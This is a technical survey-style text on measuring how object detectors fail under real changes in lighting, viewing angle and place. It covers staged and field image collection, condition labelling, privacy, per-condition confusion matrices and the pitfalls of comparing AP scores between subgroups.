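The experiment also tested whether training on digitally altered pictures improves a network's accuracy under real changes in conditions. Adding two strong methods of altering the training pictures raised ResNet-50's accuracy on digitally corrupted images from 51.7% to 57.4%, but its accuracy on ImageNet-ES fell slightly, from 50.4% to 49.1%. Training on photographs from the other half of ImageNet-ES raised accuracy to 55.8%, compared with 49.6% for the plainest training. Those photographs came from the same room, screen and camera as the test photographs, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

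The main weakness of ImageNet-ES for testing light is that its images are shown on a screen, which emits its own light, unlike a pedestrian at night. With automatic exposure, switching the lamps off changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 points.

### ImageNet-ES Diverse and the Lens method

Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, replaced the screen with printed pictures, which only reflect light. They printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 plastic sheets and fixed each in turn 28 cm from the camera. The two lamps now had six combinations of brightness, some of them uneven. With both lamps off, the photographs were black. They photographed each picture in each condition with 27 manual settings and five automatic shots, and called the resulting set of 192,000 photographs ImageNet-ES Diverse.

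The same paper introduces Lens, a method that chooses camera settings to suit the model rather than human viewers. The camera photographs the scene at several settings, the classifier processes each photograph, and Lens keeps the one with the highest confidence score. Lens doesn't require retraining the model or knowing the correct label.

The table shows the average accuracy of 12 classifiers, which scored 90.7% on the original pictures:

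| How the photograph was chosen | ImageNet-ES (screen) | ImageNet-ES Diverse (print) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Random manual setting | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| Best single setting | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best setting for each picture | 95.4% | 77.3% |

The best single setting here had the best average result across all the classifiers and both collections, so it does worse on the screen pictures than a setting chosen for one classifier. The last row overstates what a real system could do, because it counts a picture as correct if the classifier got any of its 27 photographs right, even by luck.

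Lens clearly beat automatic exposure on both collections. Its advantage over the best single setting was large on the screen pictures but only 1.5 points on the printed ones. A factory with steady lighting might therefore do nearly as well with one good fixed setting. Finding that setting requires labelled test pictures, which Lens does not need.

Speed is another difficulty, because taking all 27 photographs took 2.41 seconds, long enough for a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second to cover 3.6 metres. Using only the 18 fastest settings cut the time to 0.16 seconds. In a separate test with EfficientNet-B0, using only these settings made no real difference to accuracy on the screen pictures (77.8% before and 78.6% after). But fast settings collect little light, and accuracy on the printed pictures, which emit none, fell from 39.6% to 31.4%.

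Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Plasticity*, argue that Lens may choose a photograph that the model misclassifies with high confidence. Their method selects several photographs whose internal features in the model resemble those of ordinary ImageNet pictures, then takes a vote among them. It scored 87.9% on the screen pictures and 67.3% on the printed ones, compared with best results of 84.9% and 65.2% for versions of the classifier CLIP combined with Lens. Im and colleagues recommend the approach for scenes that stay still, such as those in inspections.

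For detectors, Baek and colleagues offer only a few example pictures of dogs. They adapted Lens to keep the photograph with the highest average confidence among boxes scoring above 0.6. This rule does not penalize missed objects, so Lens would keep a photograph in which the detector finds one pedestrian at 0.95 over one in which it finds three at 0.90. A version for street scenes would need a different rule.

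### RoboLight: composing new lighting from real photographs

Light from separate lamps adds up, which can save a tester many photographs. Suppose a pixel records 300 units with only the left lamp on and 500 with only the right lamp on. With both on, it records 800, as long as nothing moves and the sensor does not saturate. In general,

I(both lamps) = I(left lamp) + I(right lamp),

where I is the image. Eight photographs of a still scene, each with a different lamp on, are therefore enough to compose all 255 patterns of eight lamps in which at least one is lit.

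The sum has to use raw sensor values, because ordinary image files store brightness on a nonlinear scale. If a file stored the square root of the brightness, values of 300 and 500 in the two photographs would become 17.3 and 22.4, which add up to 39.7. The correct stored value for both lamps together would be √800, or 28.3.

In *RoboLight*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this principle to collect data for robots. They enclosed a robot arm and eight coloured lamps in light-blocking curtains. The arm repeated the same recorded movements under light of different colours, directions and strengths, producing 2,800 recordings. The researchers composed another 196,000 by mixing pairs of matching recordings in different proportions.

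To check the method, they recorded some of the composed conditions with real lighting, such as purple light and light from the left and right together. The composed images closely matched the real ones in brightness, while mixtures of ordinary image files did not. Robots trained on composed recordings succeeded in 34 of 60 attempts over three tasks, compared with 40 of 60 for robots trained on real ones. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance.

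Composed images contain too little noise, which matters for tests in dim light. Suppose a pixel collects 1,400 photons in bright light and 140 in dim light. A mixture of 44% of the bright image and 56% of the dim one gives the right average for half brightness, about 700 photons. But its noise is only about 18 photons, while a real photograph would have √700, or about 26. A detector might therefore find objects in the composed image that it would miss in a real one.

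Jin and colleagues also tested a robot under lighting that differed from its training conditions. Under the purple light it was trained in, the robot stacked three coloured cubes in 14 of 20 attempts. When they halved the light from the right-hand lamps, it succeeded in only 2. Most failures under changed light happened because the gripper closed in the wrong place. For the red cube, the average position error rose from 12 to 27 millimetres. This kind of error is more like a detector's misplaced box than a wrong class name.

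### Control and realism

The more tightly a tester controls a scene, the less it resembles the places where detectors are used. ImageNet-ES isolates camera settings very well, but all its objects are flat pictures. They cast no shadows of their own, and moving the camera would not reveal their other sides, so the method cannot test viewing angle. Turntable pictures show real surfaces from many sides, but the vehicles in iLab-20M are toys. ObjectNet shows real belongings in real homes, but its viewing angles are only approximate and its lighting is unknown.

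A compromise is to control the general procedure and leave the details to chance. *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017) describes images collected this way for the iCub robot, with objects moving naturally in front of the camera instead of turning on a motor. The setting is meant to reproduce the uncertainties of using a robot in practice. The pictures are more realistic, but the angles are less exact.

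The right balance between control and realism depends on the question. To find out whether darkness or distance causes a detector's misses, the tester should control both tightly, even if the images are less realistic, because realistic images can still confound the two. To test car detection, the tester could park several real vehicles in a closed yard, mark the camera positions on the ground and repeat a pairwise design by day, at dusk and at night. The vehicles should differ in colour and shape, since 300 pictures of one car only show how well the detector finds that car.

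A staged collection is much weaker at measuring false detections, which depend on what else is in the scene. A closed yard has few of the post boxes, reflective signs and wet roads that a detector might mistake for people or cars. The tester also chooses how often each condition occurs. If a third of the pictures show night scenes, the overall miss rate reflects that choice rather than the traffic on any real road.

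## Gathering images from the places where a detector is used

Field collection fills two gaps that staged photographs leave: how often a detector raises false alarms in ordinary surroundings, and how common each condition is. The tester records scenes as they happen and labels their conditions afterwards. A company testing a pedestrian detector for delivery vans might work like this:

1. Choose sites, times and cameras. The team picks streets at random from the vans' routes and records them at different hours and seasons, with the camera that the vans will carry.
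2. Record everything, including rain, glare and empty streets.
3. Sample frames. At 30 frames per second, a van moving at 10 metres per second travels only 33 cm between frames, so the team might keep one frame in every 20 seconds.
4. Label the objects. Annotators draw a box around every pedestrian without seeing what the detector reported.
5. Label the conditions, such as the light level and the direction of the sun.
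6. Separate the test images from the training images by place and date.

Careless teams often get the last step wrong, and the mistake makes the detector look better than it is.

### Near-identical frames and shared places

Biologists leave camera traps in the wild, where an animal's heat or movement triggers the camera. Each trigger usually produces a short burst of pictures, about one per second. If every burst has three pictures and a tester randomly assigns 80% of all pictures to training, a test picture has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one near-copy from the same burst in the training set. A model can therefore score well by memorizing training pictures.

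Even with the bursts kept apart, a model can score higher on pictures from places it was trained on. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. They trained models on pictures taken on even-numbered days at ten of the places, then tested them on pictures from odd-numbered days at the same places and on pictures from nine new places.

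| Model and measure | Familiar places | New places |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, whole picture (error rate) | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Classifier, picture cropped to the animal (error rate) | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Faster R-CNN detector, single pictures (mAP) | 77.1 | 70.2 |
| Faster R-CNN detector, whole bursts (mAP) | 84.8 | 84.1 |

Testing the classifier only on pictures from familiar places would have understated its error rate at new places by more than half. Even after cropping removed most of the background, the error rate more than doubled from familiar places to new ones, so the background was probably not the only cause. The cameras also differed, with some using infrared light at night and others a white flash.

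The detector lost much less, and almost nothing when the software scored whole bursts. Burst scoring uses only the most confident box in each burst, so one clear picture makes up for several dim or blurred ones. This suits a biologist counting animals, but it hides the animals the detector misses in single frames. The mAP scores also hid a serious weakness. At a threshold low enough to find 95% of the animals, only about 1% of the reported boxes were correct.

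With only nine new places, some of the gap could be due to chance, though Beery and colleagues checked that the mix of species was similar in both tests. They alternated days because a single cut-off date would have added seasonal changes in vegetation and wildlife to the comparison. That was right for isolating the effect of place, but a detector in use always processes images taken later than those it was trained on. A tester who wants to predict its future performance should also hold back the most recent recordings.

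Even careful work can leave training and test images incompletely separated. *WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of motorway road works in Germany. Xie and colleagues cut the day and night recordings into 50 stretches each and put every stretch wholly into training, validation or testing. This keeps most near-identical frames apart, but all the stretches come from one corridor 6 to 7 km long, so the test measures performance on road works that the detector has largely seen before. Xie and colleagues name the single corridor as the dataset's main limitation.

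### Finding enough rare cases

Random recording produces mostly ordinary scenes. Suppose one frame in 100 is shot facing a low sun and one in ten contains a pedestrian. If the two are independent, only one frame in 1,000 has both, and collecting 300 such frames would take about 300,000 random ones. A driver who heads west shortly before sunset could collect the same 300 in about 3,000 frames.

The road-work recordings contain 66,197 boxes around cars by day and 4,161 at night, although the night drive was about two-thirds as long. The night recordings have no buses or motorcycles, and their 39 pedestrian boxes all show the same two people.

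People collecting images oversample difficult conditions. They schedule extra trips at night or after rain, drive towards the sun when it is low, and mount cameras at unusual heights. Some cases, such as a person lying in the road, are too rare or dangerous to wait for and have to be staged.

The collector should select test images by the conditions in which they were taken, such as light and viewing angle, and never by how the detector performed on them. If a test set contained only frames in which the detector had failed, the miss rate would be 100% regardless of how often the detector fails in use.

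Oversampling also changes the average miss rate. The detector from the first section missed 12.5% of pedestrians overall when one in twenty appeared at night, but it would miss 35% if half of them appeared at night. The team also needs a smaller random recording to estimate how common each condition is.

### Labelling the conditions

The clock is the cheapest source of a light label, but six in the evening is dark in December and bright in June. The date and place solve that problem, because they determine the sun's height:

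sin(elevation) = sin φ × sin δ + cos φ × cos δ × cos h.

Here φ is the latitude, δ is the sun's angle north or south of the equator, and h is 15° for every hour before or after solar noon. At 50° north on the equinox (δ = 0), the sun is about 7° above the horizon and almost due west five and a quarter hours after solar noon. If the vehicle's satellite and motion sensors show that the camera was pointing west, the frame may contain glare. Someone still has to check whether clouds or buildings blocked the sun.

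Most cameras also save their settings in the image file, as what is called EXIF data. If automatic exposure keeps pictures about equally bright, the brightness of the scene is proportional to

(f-number)² / (exposure time × ISO).

At the same aperture, a scene photographed at 1/30 of a second and ISO 3200 is about 2,100 times darker than one photographed at 1/2000 of a second and ISO 100. This estimate fails in very dark places, where the camera reaches its exposure limits and the picture itself gets darker.

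A light meter measures light more directly, but only at its own location, and the pedestrian may be in a darker spot. The team can record the camera's height and tilt when mounting it to track the viewing angle, and a drone can log both continuously.

Measuring light levels matters because "night" covers very different scenes. Loh and Chan (2018), in *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset*, describe an earlier collection, See-in-the-Dark, whose outdoor scenes under moonlight and street lamps ranged from 0.2 to 5 lux. They sorted their own dataset, ExDark, into ten types of low light, including twilight, a single visible lamp and several strong lamps. They then used it to test older programs that mark likely objects without naming them. The programs found the largest share of objects under weak light from outside the picture or a single lamp. They did worst in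 very dark pictures and, surprisingly, in those with several strong lamps. Loh and Chan suggest that the strong lamps caused difficulty because brightly lit places are more cluttered and have irregular light sources.

A tester who groups images of a lit shopping street with images of an unlit country road could therefore miss two different problems. Even precise names for conditions are only a rough guide to a detector's behaviour. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) compared one detector's responses to many simulated conditions. They found that whether two conditions belonged to the same family, such as blur or noise, predicted hardly better than guessing whether the detector would respond to them alike.

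People usually have to look at the picture to label the weather, the road surface and the visible side of an object. Software can help, but its labels need checking. In *BDD100K*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a network to label weather and type of scene, and its average accuracy was only around 50 to 60%. Today's vision-language models can answer questions such as "Is the road wet?" for every frame and probably do better, but the team should still compare a sample of their answers with human labels.

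Wrong labels tend to make differences between conditions look smaller. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians by day and 60% at night. If the test has equal numbers of day and night pedestrians, and one in five in each group has the wrong light label, the measured miss rates are 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20% by day and 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50% at night. The measured gap is 30 points, while the true gap is 50.

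### Five collections compared

The table compares ExDark, BDD100K and the road-work set with two collections that test other kinds of change. COCO-O consists of the web images introduced in the first section. *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* (Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli, 2025) introduces RWDS, which tests detectors on unfamiliar regions.

| Collection | Source of images | Size | Condition labels | A main result |
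|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExDark | Web searches, older datasets, films, new photographs | 7,363 images | Ten types of low light | Classifier tuned on bright images: 62.8% correct on bright images, 43.2% on ExDark |
| BDD100K | Drivers' cameras in the US | 100,000 videos, one frame of each labelled for detection | Three times of day, six kinds of weather, six types of scene | Detector trained on daytime images: AP 30.6 by day, 23.6 at other times |
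| COCO-O | Web searches | 6,782 images | Search keywords | Faster R-CNN: mAP 37.4 on COCO, 25.1 in bad weather |
| RWDS | Satellites | About 547,000 labelled objects in its largest part | Climate zone, country or hurricane | Faster R-CNN on US floods: mAP 25.5 with matching training, 1.8 without |
| WorkIng | One car with six cameras and a laser scanner | Over 12,000 frames | Separate day and night drives | Camera-only detector: mAP 37 by day, 33 at night |

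Of these, BDD100K is the most useful for comparing day with night. It has about as many night videos as day videos, and tens of thousands of drivers contributed them, so no single camera or street dominates. Labelling only one frame from each 40-second video also avoids most near-duplicate images. But the 100,000 videos come from a little over 50,000 rides, about two per ride, so a tester should check that no ride appears in both the training and test sets.

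ExDark covers more kinds of darkness, but its comparison of bright and dark pictures is less controlled. The bright pictures came from COCO and the dark ones mostly from elsewhere, so part of the 20-point gap may reflect the different sources. ExDark also includes pictures from COCO, ImageNet and PASCAL VOC. Anyone testing a detector trained on those collections should remove them first.

Of the six groups of images in COCO-O, only the 961 weather images show a condition that would occur in street camera footage. Mao and colleagues found the dataset's images by searching for a keyword combined with object names, as in "cartoon + dog". Most results showed one large, centred object, so they added more object names to the searches to find busier scenes.

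For RWDS, Al-Emadi and colleagues used map coordinates to sort satellite pictures into tropical, dry and temperate zones, and to separate floods in India from floods in the United States. A third part covers four hurricanes. All six detectors they tested did worse when the training and test regions differed. The drop may be somewhat exaggerated, because they split each region's images between training and test to balance the classes, without keeping nearby places apart. Neighbouring images in both sets may have raised the scores for regions the detectors were trained on.

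Training on several regions helped. When Hurricane Florence was the target, the detector GLIP scored 53% lower on unfamiliar data than on familiar data after training on one storm, but only 25% lower after training on several. The larger number of training images may explain part of the improvement. A related study of flood mapping, *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits* (2026), found an average IoU of 0.46 over 19 new floods, compared with 0.83 on the usual benchmark. Results varied widely between floods, with an F1 score of 0.88 in Libya and 0.24 in Myanmar.

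The day and night scores for the road-work set are not directly comparable, because Xie and colleagues left buses, motorcycles and pedestrians out of the night score. There were too few of them at night to include. The camera-only detector's drop from 37 to 33 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of darkness, and it doesn't show how darkness affects the detection of pedestrians.

### Missing photographs and missing labels

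Photographers prefer well-lit, sharp pictures with the subject in the middle, and they delete many of the others. Loh and Chan found that low-light pictures make up 0.23% of COCO, 0.03% of ImageNet and 1.34% of PASCAL VOC. Camera traps avoid this bias because nobody chooses when to take each picture. *WildIng* (2026), which reuses the 2018 pictures, lists poor light, motion blur and half-hidden animals among the difficulties of camera-trap pictures.

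A field team can bring the bias back by throwing away blurred or dark frames before labelling, because the vehicle may encounter the same conditions in use. The team should set its rules for discarding frames before running the detector, and report how many frames it removed under each condition.

Objects are harder to deal with when they are missing from the ground truth because annotators could not see them. Checking neighbouring frames is often the easiest remedy. For example, when biologists cannot identify an animal in one camera-trap picture, they find a clearer picture in the same burst and follow the animal from there.

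A second sensor can also supply missing boxes. The road-work car carried a LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with its own laser light and so does not depend on street lamps. The annotators drew three-dimensional boxes, and the team checked them against the laser data and the camera images. The scanner worked nearly as well in the dark, recording an average of 44 points on each pedestrian at night compared with 51 by day, and 447 on each car compared with 481.

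For objects that stay still, the boxes can come from a brighter picture taken from the same position, as in staged photography. See-in-the-Dark pairs 5,094 very dark pictures with 424 long exposures of the same scenes, but this method doesn't work for people or moving cars. A daylight picture also works only for still objects, and it goes out of date. The day and night drives through the road works were about a week apart, and the layout changed slightly in that time.

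Annotators should mark which objects they could find only with such help. The tester can then report two miss rates, one for all pedestrians and one for those a person could see in the camera image.

### Consent and privacy

Pictures from real places usually contain people who never agreed to appear in a dataset. Sony AI, Sony's research division, tried to solve this with FHIBE, a collection for testing whether models work equally well for different groups of people. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. It contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, taken with 785 camera models. Everyone pictured signed a consent form and can withdraw at any time without losing their pay. Sony AI promises to replace withdrawn pictures as far as possible.

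The collection also shows how to document where every label came from. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports that the image files supplied the camera model, ISO, shutter speed and aperture. Participants reported the lighting, weather and camera position, and annotators judged the camera's distance and the direction of the person's head. Quality checkers could add their own answers where they disagreed. The capture time came from both the file and the participant, so a tester can compare the two.

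The FHIBE team removed bystanders and number plates by painting over them with an image generator, then checked every picture by hand. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* explains that the team chose this over blurring for stronger privacy and a natural-looking background. Xie and colleagues blurred the faces and number plates in their road-work images. Either method can affect a detector test, since a blurred face may make a pedestrian harder to find and a painted-over patch may cause a false detection. The tester can run the detector on a sample of images before and after the change and compare the results.

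FHIBE cannot replace street recordings. Each picture has only one or two participants, so there are no crowds. People could also submit old photographs of themselves, and they probably tended to choose good ones. Asking every passer-by on a busy road for written consent would be impractical.

Locations can need protection too. *Can poachers find animals from public camera trap images?* (2021), a case study in Kenya, found that pictures and their accompanying data can reveal where a camera stands. Beery and colleagues gave each picture one code for its location and another for its burst. These codes are enough to separate training data from test data without publishing coordinates, although a recognisable background may still reveal the location.

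### From failures to new training images

When a test reveals a weak condition, the usual remedy is to collect more training images of it. Yu and colleagues measured what this can achieve. They trained three versions of Faster R-CNN on 30,000 BDD100K images each, changing only the mix of daytime and other images:

| Training images | AP by day | AP at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime only | 30.6 | 23.6 |
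| Other times only | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| Random mix | 29.5 | 26.0 |

The mix raised AP by 2.4 points at night, dawn and dusk, and lowered it by 1.1 points in daytime. Some of the original 7-point gap therefore came from the detector's unfamiliarity with low-light images. The rest may come from lost information or harder scenes, which extra training images cannot fully correct.

Adding images works better than replacing them. Loh and Chan retrained a classifier with bright and dark pictures in different proportions. When they kept the total constant, replacing a fifth of the bright pictures with dark ones raised accuracy on dark pictures from 43.2% to 52.8% and lowered it on bright ones by only 0.6 points. Replacing all of them raised accuracy on dark pictures to 62.6% but lowered it on bright ones from 62.8% to 46.3%. When they kept all the bright pictures and added an equal number of dark ones,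 the classifier scored over 63% on both.

Images from the place where a detector is used can make a much larger difference. Xie and colleagues trained their camera-only detector on DrivIng, a general driving dataset recorded with a similar arrangement of sensors. When tested on road works, it scored 11 mAP by day and 7 at night. With road-work recordings added to the training, it scored 37 and 40. Also adding simulated road works raised the scores to 41 and 44. Training on simulated images alone gave scores of 1 and 0.

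Where the new images come from also matters. In the camera-trap experiments, training on all the pictures from the ten training places instead of half of them raised the classifier's accuracy on cropped pictures from new places only from 83.0% to 83.4%. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) recommend combining a general animal detector with a classifier trained on a small set of labelled local pictures when moving to a new region.

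After retraining, the team needs a fresh test set, even if the old test images stayed out of training. The team chose the new training data to correct the detector's errors on those images, so the detector may have improved more on those scenes than on others. The old set is still useful for checking that nothing has become worse. The road-work scores come from the same corridor as the added training images, so measuring the gain fairly would require later recordings from other road works.

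## One confusion matrix for each condition

Once the test images have condition labels, the tester can make a confusion matrix for each condition. The matrix separates pedestrians that the detector classified as cyclists from those it did not detect at all, whereas a miss rate counts both together.

The example in this section is an invented test of a street detector. The images contain 2,000 pedestrians and 400 cyclists, and the confidence threshold is 0.25. The detector misses 109 of the pedestrians, or 5.45%.

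### Building the matrix

When software calculates AP, it scores each class separately. For a confusion matrix, it has to match boxes to objects regardless of class, because otherwise a box labelled "cyclist" could never match a pedestrian. It works like this:

1. Discard every box below the confidence threshold.
2. Calculate the IoU (the measure of overlap) between each remaining box and each real object, whatever their classes.
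3. Pair the box and object that overlap most, then the best pair among those left, and stop when no pair has an IoU of at least 0.5.
4. Count each pair in the row of its true class and the column of its reported class.
5. Count each leftover object as not reported, and each leftover box in a row for background.

For the invented test, the result is:

| True class | Reported as pedestrian | Reported as cyclist | Not reported |
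|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1,891 | 22 | 87 |
| Cyclist | 12 | 360 | 28 |
| Background | 150 | 40 | – |

Of the 109 missed pedestrians, the detector labeled 22 as cyclists and did not report the other 87. Precision comes from the column instead of the row. The detector reported 2,053 pedestrians, of which 1,891 were real, so its precision is 92%.

The order of matching can change the counts. Suppose the detector draws two boxes around one pedestrian, a "cyclist" with an IoU of 0.82 and a "pedestrian" with an IoU of 0.80. Step 3 pairs her with the cyclist box, so the matrix shows a class error and a false pedestrian detection, although ordinary scoring would count her as found. *Fine-tuned Pre-trained Mask R-CNN Models for Surface Object Detection* (2020) discusses this problem and gives priority to pairs whose classes agree. The invented counts follow that rule. *Understanding metric-related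 pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists several other rules, such as starting with the most confident box. Any of them can work, but the tester has to use the same one for every condition.

A real matrix can be very lopsided. *PanoDent-KD* (2026) tested a detector with five classes on 2,686 dental X-rays, at a confidence threshold of 0.34. It gave the wrong class to only 3 objects, but it missed 1,080 and reported 1,967 that were not there. The detector could tell the classes apart almost perfectly, and its difficulty was in telling objects from background. Its miss rate also ranged from 0.9% for one class to 29.5% for another. (The paper puts the reported classes in the rows and the true classes in the columns, so it's worth checking the labels before reading any such table.)

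### Splitting by light and viewing angle

To split the test, the tester builds one matrix for each combination of conditions. With two light levels and two viewing angles, the four pedestrian rows are:

| Condition | Pedestrians | Found | Called cyclists | Not reported | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, front | 1,200 | 1,164 | 6 | 30 | 3% |
| Day, side | 500 | 475 | 5 | 20 | 5% |
| Night, front | 240 | 216 | 2 | 22 | 10% |
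| Night, side | 60 | 36 | 9 | 15 | 40% |

The detector misses 40% of pedestrians viewed from the side at night. Splitting the results by one condition at a time would not have revealed this, because the easier cases in each group lower the average. The miss rate is 16% for all night pedestrians and 8.75% for all side views. Side views at night make up 3% of the pedestrians but 22% of the misses.

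The miss rate for side views at night, 40%, is also higher than the separate effects of light and angle would suggest. By day, the miss rate is 1.67 times as high for side views as for front views. The same ratio at night would raise the miss rate from 10% for front views to about 17% for side views, which is 10 misses among 60 pedestrians instead of 24. With only 60 pedestrians, the true rate could be well above or below 40%, but the tester has good reason to look for a cause specific to side views in the dark.

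Single-condition rates can mislead in another way. Front views have a miss rate of 4.2% and side views 8.75%, but 17% of the front views are at night compared with 11% of the side views. The side views therefore have an unfair advantage. To remove it, the tester can give both groups the same share of night pedestrians, here the 15% found in the whole test:

- front: 0.85 × 3% + 0.15 × 10% = 4.05%;
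- side: 0.85 × 5% + 0.15 × 40% = 10.25%.

The gap grows from 4.6 to 6.2 points.

Splitting the data further quickly leaves too few pedestrians in each group. The staged collection described earlier has 160 combinations of light, direction and distance, which would leave an average of 12.5 pedestrians in each. It is better to choose a few combinations before the test, based on which failures are plausible and where a miss would be most dangerous.

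### What each kind of error suggests

The detector drew good boxes around the 9 night pedestrians it misclassified as cyclists, so lack of light is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The training data may have included too few night images of people walking, seen from the side, and a long stride in the dark can look a bit like someone on a bicycle. The natural remedy is to add night images of both pedestrians and cyclists from the side. The tester should also check the ground truth, since annotators may disagree about how to label a person pushing a bicycle.

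The 15 unreported pedestrians are harder to interpret. A good next step is to rerun the detector with no confidence threshold. Suppose 8 of the 15 then have a well-placed pedestrian box with low confidence, 3 have a box that covers only the head and chest, and 4 have no box. More night images in training might raise the confidence of the 8. The 3 partial boxes suggest that dark trousers blended into the road. For the other 4, the tester can brighten the picture and look for the pedestrian. If a person can't see one either, the remedy is probably better headlamps or another sensor.

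Low-confidence boxes like those 8 may be common. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) examined the internal steps of several detectors on COCO images. When a detector missed an object, it had most often drawn a box in the right place but then classified the contents as background. Some detectors first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify each one, so they can also miss an object because no proposed region covered it. These two failures need different fixes, even though they look the same in the output.

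The tester can also run a second detector. Xie and colleagues do this in their road-work tests and mark the scenes where one detector succeeds and another fails. If the second detector finds a pedestrian that the first missed in the same image, the image contained enough information and the first detector can probably be improved. If every detector fails, the scene may be too hard, or the detectors may share a gap in their training.

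A developer can address false detections by adding training images of whatever caused them. In the invented test, the detector reports 90 false pedestrians in the 850 day images and 60 in the 300 night images, so the rate per image nearly doubles at night, from 0.11 to 0.20. If most of the false detections at night are reflections on wet roads, the developer can add images of wet roads with nobody on them.

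Software can do some of this sorting. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used tool that separates wrong classes, badly placed boxes, boxes with both faults, duplicates, boxes on background and missed objects. In the tests reported in *What's in the Black Box?*, about half of all unmatched objects counted as missed (47% for Faster R-CNN and 52% for RetinaNet). The others had a nearby box with the wrong class or a poor position.

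### False detections have no viewing angle

The 60 false pedestrians at night belong in the night matrix, but they can't go into a matrix for front or side views, because only real pedestrians face a direction.

Counting all 60 false detections against each group would make their precision differ mostly because fewer pedestrians are seen from the side. Ignoring the few cyclists that the detector called pedestrians, precision at night would be 216 / 276 = 78% for front views and 36 / 96 = 38% for side views. Even if the detector found side views as reliably as front views, it would find 54 of the 60 side-view pedestrians, and their precision would be only 54 / 114 = 47%.

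For viewing angle, the matrix is better without a background row. Some detectors estimate which way a pedestrian is facing, and a tester could sort the false boxes by that estimate, but the estimate would describe the detector's mistake rather than anything in the scene.

### Why AP is hard to compare between subgroups

AP combines precision with recall, so it has the same problem. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the pedestrians in each of two groups and reports 60 false detections in each, with the right and wrong boxes evenly mixed at every confidence level. AP is then roughly recall times precision, which is 0.9 × 0.78 = 0.70 for a group of 240 pedestrians and 0.9 × 0.47 = 0.43 for a group of 60. The detector is equally good at finding both groups, but the smaller one has a much lower AP.

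Deleting the labels of front-view pedestrians to score the side views alone can lower the AP further, because the 216 correct boxes on front views then count as false detections. Precision for side views at night falls to 36 / 312, or 12%. The scoring software has to ignore those boxes instead.

One correction is to calculate precision as if every group had the same number of objects:

adjusted precision = R × N / (R × N + F),

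where R is the group's recall, F is its number of false detections and N is the common number of objects. With N = 150, both groups in the example have an adjusted precision of 135 / 195, or 69%. This is reasonable for comparing day with night if the two sets have equal numbers of images. For viewing angle, F is still unknown, so the miss rate is the better measure.

Mean AP can also change because the classes change. The road-work tests of Xie and colleagues include a detector called CenterPoint, which uses only a laser scanner. Its mAP was 0.76 by day and 0.78 at night, as if darkness had helped. But the night score leaves out buses, motorcycles and pedestrians. For the four classes in both tests, the AP scores were:

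| Class | CenterPoint, day | CenterPoint, night | PETR, day | PETR, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Trucks | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Trailers | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Barriers | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Mean of the four | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

With the same classes in both tests, CenterPoint's small gain becomes a drop of 11 points. PETR, the camera-only detector, drops by 13 or 14 points instead of the published 4. Darkness is unlikely to have caused CenterPoint's drop, since the scanner supplies its own light. Xie and colleagues trained separate versions for day and night, and the night version had far fewer training examples. The recordings contain 511 different trailers by day and 48 at night.

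### One threshold or several

A detector in a car normally runs at one confidence threshold. The tester should use that threshold for every group so that the results describe what the car would do.

Choosing the best threshold for each group can hide a problem. Suppose the tester lowers the threshold to 0.05 for night side views alone. The detector finds the 8 pedestrians who had low-confidence boxes, and the miss rate for that group falls from 40% to 27%. But no car could apply a separate threshold to side views, because it would have to determine that a pedestrian was side-on before detecting the pedestrian.

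A separate threshold for night is more realistic, because a car can measure the light. If the car switches thresholds after dark, the test should do the same. The tester must then also report the extra false detections that the lower threshold causes. If false pedestrian detections in 300 night images rise from 60 to 400, the car may brake for no reason far too often.

Testing at several confidence thresholds shows how much a result depends on the threshold. In the study by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, YOLOv12-S missed more pedestrians seen from the side than from behind. The gap was 1.1 percentage points with no threshold, 3.7 at 0.25, 6.0 at 0.5 and 7.7 at 0.75. The detector had drawn boxes around most of the pedestrians seen from the side, but with lower confidence scores.

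### Which poses detectors miss most

Khoshkdahan and colleagues took their pictures from EuroCity Persons Dense Pose, a set of 34,720 street images. Annotators had marked 17 body points on each pedestrian and the direction each one faced. The pedestrians were all more than 60 pixels tall. Software used the body points to work out whether each pedestrian's legs were together and elbows straight.

Five of the eight detectors (ALFNet, Cascade R-CNN, CSP, MGAN and F2DNet) were designed or specially trained to find pedestrians. The other three were versions of YOLOv12, one of them retrained on pedestrian images. The paper gives overall miss rates and the gaps between groups. Together with the size of each group, these imply the following average miss rates at a threshold of 0.25:

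| Pose or direction | Share of pedestrians | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Legs together | 39% | 26.6% |
| Legs apart or knee bent | 61% | 19.8% |
| Elbows straight | 75% | 23.7% |
| An elbow bent | 25% | 18.8% |
| Seen from the side | 31% | 25.5% |
| Seen from the front | 39% | 22.5% |
| Seen from behind | 30% | 19.2% |

Among these groups, detection was worst for people standing with their legs together and nearly as bad for people seen from the side. Both groups matter for safety, because someone standing with their legs together may be waiting to cross, and someone side-on to the car is often already crossing.

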